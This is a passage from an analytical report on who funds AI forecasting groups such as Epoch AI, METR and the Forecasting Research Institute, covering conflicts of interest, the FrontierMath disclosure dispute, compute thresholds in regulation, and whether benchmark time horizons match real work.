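Epoch's other listed clients include METR, which commissioned a software engineering benchmark. Epoch doesn't say what any of its clients paid, and it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000.

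When Epoch considers a contract, it asks whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether the work will become public, and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It sometimes gives advice that stays private, such as sensitive work for governments, and the independence rule doesn't cover that advice. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it will estimate what a policy would do, such as how many developers a regulation would cover.

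Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks should rise if AI advances quickly, giving it more money when its work matters most. But Epoch may then own shares in companies whose chip sales it estimates. Nothing suggests that this has changed an estimate. If Epoch published its holdings, outsiders could check whether it tends to overestimate the sales of companies it owns shares in but not those of others, which would be evidence of bias.

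### The other forecasting groups

The Forecasting Research Institute also depends on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records $6,305,675 over three years, awarded in December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists a further $10,080,000 over three years from February 2025, and three awards of $60,000 to $150,000.

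Open Philanthropy also funded particular projects at the institute. It gave $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $100,000 towards a benchmark of language models as forecasters (*Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). Another $358,850 paid for forecasts of the results of "tripwire" tests, which are meant to show when an AI system has reached a dangerous level of ability (*Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations*). Together with the grants described above, these awards add up to about $18.2 million.

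AI Impacts started on far less. Grace reported that its 2015 funding was $58,010, with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

Tallinn is a major donor to several other groups. In his 2025 grant round, twelve evaluators estimated how useful extra money would be to each applicant, and he decided how far to defer to each evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations of $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the largest listed, $750,000 for Metaculus and $548,000 for METR.

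Some of this money depended on other donors. METR would get $120,000 outright and up to $428,000 more only if others also gave. The fund introduced these matching pledges partly to make groups less dependent on it. The evaluators can come from the same small field. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, who also comments on the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The groups have different rules on money from AI companies. Epoch accepts contracts and relies on editorial independence to protect its published work. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. The Forecasting Research Institute advises leading AI companies, though the grant records don't show whether the companies pay for the advice. Metaculus sells forecasts to clients, while the AI Futures Project relies on donations.

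A group that refuses a company's money can still depend on it for access. METR wasn't paid for reporting on Anthropic's research, but Anthropic could still cut non-public information from the report. On this point, METR had less control than Epoch asks for in paid work.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Until 2026, Coefficient Giving had a separate fund for forecasting. It had invited proposals for AI systems that forecast or help people reason, and planned to award $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. On 25 February, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

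The fund stopped operating on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, and the chief executive's annual letter of 12 March doesn't mention it.

Groups that forecast AI have done well since the fund closed. Epoch received $2.74 million that month and $22.7 million seven months later. The change was probably harder on groups whose forecasting tools have no close connection to AI, because they now have to compete with AI safety projects for money or look elsewhere. One such group is QURI, which builds software for making estimates. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, written by someone at the group, says that raising even much less than $1 million had been difficult, and that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient's Forecasting Fund had both closed fairly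 quickly.

A partial replacement has come from EA Funds, which manages donations for the effective altruism movement. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, which will mainly support work on AI safety and governance but will also support forecasting.

The closure came during a dispute over whether donors should fund forecasting at all. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive defended the work in a reply and declared his own interest. He said the institute had shown evidence of its influence mainly to its funders because much of that evidence was confidential. The funders are therefore best placed to judge whether the money was well spent.

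### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong wrote that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the time o3 was announced, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch had kept some back to check results, and OpenAI had agreed verbally not to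 train on the ones it could see.

The secrecy harmed some mathematicians, who had helped a company without being able to decide whether they wanted to. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but OpenAI could have benefited without breaking its promise, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Epoch published this result even though it embarrassed OpenAI, its client. The result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer edition of the problems.

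The withheld problems can directly test whether access matters. Suppose an OpenAI model solves 50 of 100 problems that the company has seen and 6 of 20 that it hasn't. Access could explain the gap of 20 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The withheld problems might also be harder. Epoch could check this by giving both sets to a rival's model, whose developer has seen neither. If that model also does 20 points worse on the withheld set, difficulty is the likely explanation.

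GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 made this test less necessary. If Epoch was still withholding any Tier 4 problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them, and access to the other problems can't explain that.

Epoch has since changed its disclosure policy. *Our Funding*, an early 2025 version of its funding page, named OpenAI as a partner on FrontierMath and promised impartial research. In the current version, Epoch also commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Some of FrontierMath's funding now comes from other sources, including $70,000 from Coefficient for improvements and the Schmidt Sciences grant, which supported a pilot of unsolved problems.

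But OpenAI is still a client, and it commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, the year Epoch corrected the benchmark. OpenAI has an interest in which errors Epoch fixes because its own models are scored on the benchmark. The corrections apply to every company's models, so they don't necessarily favour OpenAI. Readers could check this if Epoch published how much each company's scores changed between the old and new editions.

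### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI. Its stated aim is to automate all work. Shortly before, Epoch had published the GATE model and Erdil and Barnett's article on the value of automating ordinary work. In hindsight, both looked like parts of a business case for the company.

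Erdil and Besiroglu's long timelines are hard to explain as simple hype, however, because a date of 2045 or later is unlikely to attract an investor who wants quick results. But a company that sells training tools can earn money long before AI automates everything, so the business could be profitable even on these timelines.

An outsider would need to know when the founders began planning the company to judge whether it influenced the research. They may have written the article first and then decided to act on it, in which case the belief led to the business. But if they were already looking for investors, they should have told readers. Either way, other people can check the argument by running GATE with their own inputs. Owen's later report at Epoch put more weight on scientific research than on ordinary work, which suggests that the founders' view hadn't become the organisation's position.

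Some people worried about AI risk had a different complaint, that donations meant to help society prepare for AI had supported researchers who then used their work to speed up automation. This complaint concerns how the research is used, not whether it is accurate. Epoch AI concedes that many of its projects may help advance AI, but says it chooses them because their main purpose is public understanding. It adds that its staff disagree about whether AI progress will be good for the world.

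### Donors with money in AI

Several of the donors have invested in AI. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, also invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz has said that they moved much of their stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which would direct the gains to charity. Their foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient's largest funding partner. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list the same $10,080,000 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave Epoch $200,000 for a pilot benchmark, runs a hedge fund that invests on the expectation that AI will progress rapidly.

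These links may become more common. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) predicts that the AI boom will bring a surge of new philanthropy. Much of that money would probably come from people who own shares in AI companies.

These donors' grants don't always serve their interests as investors, who gain if others come to expect rapid AI progress. Tallinn supports the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters want AI companies to slow down. His investments could lose value if governments or companies followed that advice.

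A donor's beliefs may influence forecasters more than its investments do. Coefficient Giving gives heavily to AI safety, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, cites Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy results to explain why he now expects continued fast progress. His foundation pays for two of those three sources. A forecaster who shows AI advancing quickly may therefore help persuade a donor to spend more on AI, including on forecasters. Customers won't necessarily counter this influence, since AI companies also benefit from appearing to make fast progress.

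The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the clearest evidence that funding does not simply bias forecasts towards the funder's views. Its superforecasters were far less worried about AI than Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had been. Open Philanthropy awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for its account of the tournament, and later gave it $10 million more.

Forecasts have mostly not overestimated the pace of AI progress, which is further evidence against the idea that donors push forecasters towards alarm. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it did, and the institute's panel has repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least through mid-2026. Epoch's chip counts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. In October 2026, the month of its largest grant, Epoch reported that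 growth in AI chip sales had slowed since 2023.

This test can detect bias in the answers, but not in the choice of questions. Coefficient's general support leaves that choice largely to Epoch, but the foundation also pays the Forecasting Research Institute to study existential risk, and Epoch to track data centres. A donor more interested in AI's effect on wages or schools might have paid for different forecasts, and the test can't include forecasts that nobody made.

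## Have these forecasts changed decisions in government and philanthropy?

Donors pay for AI forecasts largely in the hope that officials, companies and other donors will use them to make better decisions. It is hard to tell whether this happens, because people rarely say what persuaded them. The best evidence is when lawmakers or donors name a forecast as a reason for a law or grant. A citation in an official document is weaker evidence, since officials often look for figures to support decisions they have already made. A private briefing shows only that forecasters had access, and some claims of influence rest on the forecasters' word alone.

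### Who chose the compute thresholds?

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can partly check it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents.

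President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about models above the threshold and show how they had tested them (Clark, 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used 10²⁶ in the frontier AI law it passed later that year.

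No public record links either number to Epoch. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write only that the European threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, co-wrote the study and would probably have known if Epoch's data had determined the threshold.

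Both thresholds are consistent with Epoch's estimate that training GPT-4, the leading model while lawmakers were negotiating, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, so Europe's rule would have covered GPT-4, while no publicly known model had reached the American threshold. Officials seem to have based the thresholds on the best models of the day, and any rough estimate of GPT-4's training compute would have been enough for that.

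The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, uses Epoch's work to estimate that a training run at the Act's threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Legislators had agreed on that threshold, 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a year earlier.

Epoch has a better claim to have influenced how the law works in practice. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and Erben and colleagues wrote their study for it. They recommend that companies estimate training compute both by counting operations and from their hardware, the two methods Epoch uses, so that a regulator can compare the results. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says the pool's work "informed" the Commission's guidelines on which developers the rules cover, which could mean that officials adopted a method or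 only that they read about it.

### How many models will cross the lines?

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but couldn't be sure about. If all 22 were above it, the count would be two thirds higher.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch first projects the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been in the past, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the frontier. It then samples as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to publish, and counts those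 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch's staff lowered the investment figures in the two higher scenarios after calculating that all the training runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. The counts include only notable models and treat a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A regulator that assessed each version separately would have more work.

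*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. This is a separate forecast, but it isn't fully independent evidence because it mainly uses Epoch's data. If Epoch has missed models that companies never announced, both forecasts are too low.

Erben and colleagues thought a threshold of 10²⁵ would already catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They proposed using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Their projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

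Raising the threshold once would not help for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a move to 10²⁶ would help for roughly that long. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its size. A threshold tied to the largest run would adjust automatically, but smaller developers would find it hard to plan around, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.

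A higher threshold also misses models that later match today's best with less compute. Lowering it to catch them would also bring in many old models. Erben and colleagues prefer to keep the threshold high and deal with the efficient models by other means, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below it.

Another proposal is to use benchmark scores to spot developers who underreport their training compute. Epoch's version of this technique is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A company that honestly declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily look as if it had used 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a regulator could use the result to start an inquiry but not to prove a violation.

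The recommendation to raise the threshold is awkward for Epoch AI, which has a rule against recommending policies. Epoch says it might point out that a regulation will stay narrow only if the threshold rises, but its director signed the study that recommended raising it. The study includes a disclaimer that its authors don't speak for their organisations, so Epoch has technically followed its rule, though an official reading the study might not notice the distinction.

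The Commission has moved slowly. In 2025 it planned to discuss an update with member states at a meeting on 18 September, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Even if the Commission adopted a higher threshold, it would be hard to credit Epoch, since so many others had asked for the same thing.

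### Citations and briefings

Outside the threshold debate, most of the documented influence on governments consists of citations and meetings.

| Reader | Documented use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | A 2025 note on AI competition cites Epoch | Citation |
| International Energy Agency | Its 2025 report on energy and AI cites Epoch | Citation |
| International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments | Cites Forecasting Research Institute studies, according to the institute | Citation |
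| Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical review | Uses Epoch's data; cites the institute, according to the institute | Citation |
| EU AI Office | Hired Epoch for technical consultations | Private advice |
| British government | Hired Epoch; heard presentations from both groups | Private advice |
| US Congress | Members and staff heard briefings from Epoch | Private briefing |
| Congressional Budget Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Heard presentations from the institute | Private briefing |

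Some of these readers are also customers. The AI Index worked with Epoch on a report about the cost of AI development, so its use of Epoch's data is weaker evidence that outsiders value Epoch's work than a citation from the Federal Reserve is.

Epoch AI also publishes testimonials from a survey of its readers. A policy specialist at the KIRA Center says a report on Germany's AI computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch's clusters database and informed conversations with senior German policymakers. A researcher at another institute reports that people in Washington trust Epoch because they don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Epoch asked for these comments and chose which to print. They are good evidence that policy staff use the data, but none describes a decision that would have gone differently without it.

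The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says its work has informed AI companies' safety policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. He also says the institute has advised senior American national security officials, some of whom became interested when its ForecastBench results suggested that AI would soon match the best human forecasters, but he can't publish the details.

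One reader replied that companies' safety policies are poor or ignored, and that advice from forecasters who think catastrophe unlikely may have made the policies worse. The chief executive answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answer deals with the suspicion that sceptical superforecasters had overridden the specialists, but it doesn't show that any company became safer.

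*AI 2027* reached politicians without a commission or a briefing programme. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that he had read it. This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast reached the top of government, but reading a scenario doesn't commit anyone to its authors' advice. Its story of America racing China to superintelligence could persuade some officials to slow AI development and others to speed it up.

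### A platform built for officials

INFER, the successor to the Foretell tournament, took its questions from American officials so that each forecast would have a user from the start. It had little trouble finding willing forecasters, and the public made more than 200,000 forecasts before it closed. RAND had renamed the programme the RAND Forecasting Initiative before closing it.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, the company behind the tournament's software, says it is hard to sell forecasts to the government. Suppliers need introductions from former senior officials, who are some of the most sought-after people in Washington. Even if an agency is interested, the contract can take months or prove impossible under the agency's purchasing rules. He thinks an $8 million grant sounds large only to people who don't know what it costs to bring forecasting into a federal agency's daily work.

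His two companies have served more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks since 2006. He says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He has watched managers ignore accurate forecasts of product demand and budget overruns. Acting on such a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

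As a supplier, he has a reason to blame the customers, and customers who leave may not give their real reasons. But his account is also unfavourable to companies that sell accurate forecasts, because it implies that better forecasts alone won't change decisions. His company now presents probabilities as part of a wider analysis of a few plausible futures. He would like donors to fund studies of organisations that do use forecasts, and experiments in which leaders agree beforehand how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, an agency might agree to begin stockpiling chips if the chance of a blockade of Taiwan passes 20%. Officials could still refuse to act, but they would have to explain why.

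### Grants and careers

Philanthropy offers clearer cases, partly because the largest donor has explained its reasoning. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a high priority in 2016 because of Karnofsky's forecast. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance, told Epoch in 2025 that timelines were still "a key crux" for its AI strategy. His team had been working on a new analysis of timelines and often took its inputs from Epoch, so the foundation was still making its own forecasts after several people behind its published reports had left.

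Forecast dates matter most when a funder is choosing between kinds of grant. A scholarship for a five-year doctorate makes sense if powerful AI is likely to arrive in 2045, but will produce a researcher too late if it is likely by 2028. The decision to fund AI safety at all depends less on the date. In Karnofsky's view, raising the probability of powerful AI by 2036 from 20% to 40% might change which projects the foundation chose but not its basic priority.

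Individuals face a similar choice when they decide whether to study or take a job now. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses AI timelines in its advice, and the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive calls the effect of such forecasts on careers "major". He does not say how many people changed their plans.

The best-documented effect of the institute's own work is a grants programme for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and their answers suggested that progress on them would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. The institute's chief executive says he was told the tournament helped prompt the programme.

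The forecasters underestimated AI progress, but this didn't undermine the decision, since faster progress made new benchmarks more urgent. Critics ask for evidence like this programme, a public decision that cites the forecast in writing, though the foundation behind it was already paying for the institute's research.

### Was the money worth it?

In 2026, a successful forecaster challenged the whole field. He had led the rankings for about a year on Manifold, a prediction platform that mostly uses play money, and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He wrote that the effective altruism movement had put nearly $100 million and, he guessed, thousands of person-years into forecasting, but couldn't point to demonstrably better decisions.

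He compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts go looking for problems it might solve. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. He thinks donors can reasonably make risky grants in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly, but should stop if none do. Other causes, he notes, have produced results such as hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He suspects that forecasting survives because the community enjoys it as a game and mistakes it for useful work.

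The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive agreed with many of these concerns. He was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimate AI, and said the institute hadn't yet identified the experts people should trust. It had also struggled to fit conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs, and to combine quick group forecasts with deep research. Few of the experts it surveyed expected the enormous changes that AI companies' leaders predict, which made it harder to test those predictions against forecasts of more gradual change.

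But he rejected the comparison with malaria nets. He thinks forecasting research resembles Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, or Epoch and the policy think tanks, whose benefits are spread across many users and hard to count. Governments may soon spend billions responding to AI's effects on the economy, guided mostly by economists' advice. Recording what economists and other groups expect will let officials see later who was right, and forecasting research costs a tiny fraction of that spending.

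Another participant said that little of the defence remained without the arguments about AI, so donors should judge the institute against other AI safety projects, which is a higher standard. The chief executive accepted that comparison and proposed treating AI measurement as a separate category. The critic replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it.

Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed with part of the criticism. He prefers long investigations such as *AI 2027*, which give people new ways of thinking, to large numbers of quick probabilities. The critic also had doubts about *AI 2027*. He expects the public to stop listening to people who worry about AI if its boldest predictions prove wrong, such as the prediction that most staff at the leading AI company can't usefully contribute by June 2027. Lifland shared the worry but had found that readers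 mostly judged the scenario by how close events came to it, rather than by whether each date was right.

The critic's $100 million figure includes prediction platforms, a programming language for estimates and investments in companies. He names recipients but gives no itemised total. Open Philanthropy's listed awards to the Forecasting Research Institute come to about $18 million, so most of the $100 million went to something other than the institute's work on AI. A poor return on platforms would be weak evidence about the value of an expert panel.

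His main criticism still has force. The chief executive pointed to one public decision, the benchmarks programme, and a list of readers. Comparing the institute with Our World in Data sets a fairer standard, but it shows only that people use the work, not that they make better decisions because of it. The institute also has targets for prominent citations, which can reward the spread of errors. Its mistaken estimate of a 23% chance of rapid progress spread before it was corrected, and each repetition would have counted towards those targets.

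Confidentiality could reasonably explain the missing evidence, since national security officials rarely let advisers describe their decisions. But outsiders can't tell whether a confidential meeting changed any decision. The funders who have seen the private evidence haven't given a clear verdict either. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund without explanation but kept supporting forecasting through other programmes.

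Researchers could gather better evidence of forecasts' influence without waiting for private cases to become public. An economist involved in a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies suggested collecting those cases and estimating how much spending each forecast had affected. The economist knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's effects but was working on one. Donors could also test whether forecasts change their decisions by writing down how they would divide a budget before seeing a forecast, then recording any changes afterwards. If the division never changes, they don't need to pay for the forecasts.

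## Do the forecasting groups share assumptions that could be wrong?

Forecasting groups may give donors and officials similar answers partly because the groups share people, money and data. If one popular measurement is misleading, it could distort most of their forecasts.

### How much the groups overlap

Forecasters often move between groups or belong to two at once. Eli Lifland helped found Samotsvety and now forecasts for the AI Futures Project. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, once contributed to AI Impacts. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on biological anchors, now works at METR, according to Mowshowitz. Half of Samotsvety's listed members are also Good Judgment superforecasters.

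Coefficient Giving is the largest known donor to both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn's money has gone to Epoch, the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and METR. Many of the people involved argue about forecasts on the same two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Users there exposed OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath and a 23% figure that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported, but people who think the whole subject is misguided have little reason to post there.

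The groups also build on one another's estimates.

| Input | Producer | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute and algorithms | Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving; Crox's update of Davidson's takeoff model |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | AI Futures Project; METR; Anthropic and OpenAI, through their own versions |
| Time horizon | METR | AI Futures Project; Forecasting Research Institute, as a question for its panel |
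| Compute needed for transformative AI | Cotra, at Open Philanthropy | Davidson's takeoff model |
| Argument about power-seeking AI | Carlsmith, at Open Philanthropy | Samotsvety; Good Judgment |
| Speed-up of research at Anthropic | METR | AI Futures Project |

METR's time horizon may be the most widely reused of these. The AI Futures Project once called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the year's pace partly by METR's doubling time, which had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project said METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason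 for its new dates, according to Mowshowitz.

Sometimes a calculation hides the shared input. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of five points on Epoch's index goes with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure of about four. The match can't confirm METR's trend, because the conversion rate comes from METR's measurements.

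Suppose five groups each forecast the year of AGI with a typical error of ten years. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the five forecasts has a typical error of about 4.5 years. Now suppose all five rely on one measurement, which gives them a shared error of typically eight years, and each group's own judgement adds an independent error of six. Each forecast is still typically off by ten years (8² + 6² = 10²), but the average is off by about 8.4, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ. The five forecasts together are then about as informative as 1.4 independent ones.

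Agreement between groups isn't confirmation when they started from the same numbers. Using the same good data is still reasonable, because a group that ignored Epoch's records to be independent would probably forecast worse.

### Compute as the driver of progress

Epoch's projections, Cotra's report and Davidson's takeoff model all treat compute as the main driver of AI progress. In October 2025 many people doubted that more compute would be enough. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that critics thought AI wouldn't do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually from experience, or its design changed in some other major way.

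Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. Wiblin saw no progress during those two months on any of the supposed obstacles. The best explanation he has heard is that developers used more data, compute and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that more compute still improves AI at programming, where software can check whether an answer works. For other jobs, AI may still need the new designs that critics were asking for.

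Research at Anthropic presents a different problem for forecasts based on compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although they leave open how much came from AI. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic also spends on staff, experiments and AI agents. If inputs explain the acceleration, progress will slow when spending does, but if AI assistance explains it, forecasts that look only at training compute will predict progress that is too slow, as Cotra's did.

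Compute also has to keep growing. The world's available compute is tripling each year, but Wiblin estimates that the number of machines that print the chips grows only about 20% a year. The remaining factor of 2.5 has to come mostly from faster chips and from giving AI a larger share of chip production, and that share can't rise forever. Demand is strong for now. The cost of buying a given amount of compute usually falls by about 30% a year, yet the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin calculated that the data centres built in 2026 would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of over $200 billion a year by December, about a third of the amount needed.

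### Benchmarks and real work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, METR cautioned that models at the time couldn't reliably do even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It was unsure how the rapid gains on its tasks corresponded to real-world effects.

Wiblin also cautions that the people METR timed were new to the software they worked on, and that someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. He adds that a model's success at the 50% horizon varies by task. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so running it again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

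In November 2026 Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the benchmark figures with new internal data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their AI agents succeed at real tasks of different lengths. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. *AI 2027* had overestimated these time horizons by a factor of more than 100.

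A constant gap of this kind would delay what the groups forecast but not rule it out. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months. If experts are ten times as fast as the people METR timed, that alone cuts the factor to 3.3 and the lag to about seven months. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecasters had said there could be a significant gap.

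His more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

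Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to those two rates gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are shakier because they lie well outside the range of task lengths in the data. The results suggest that agents now complete long tasks much more often but have become only slightly more dependable on short ones. That small gain in dependability would matter to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it.

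Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide some progress. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. A team that switched from delegating the first kind to the second would see its success rate fall by 54 points even if the model stayed the same. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

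METR has started to test messier work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon that November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both results support Naam's view, although some of METR's measures still showed exponential improvement.

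### Can Naam and METR both be right?

An agent can save time without being reliable, so Naam's argument may be compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and explaining the task and checking the result take half an hour. The researcher spends half an hour every time and another three hours in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. That averages about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast.

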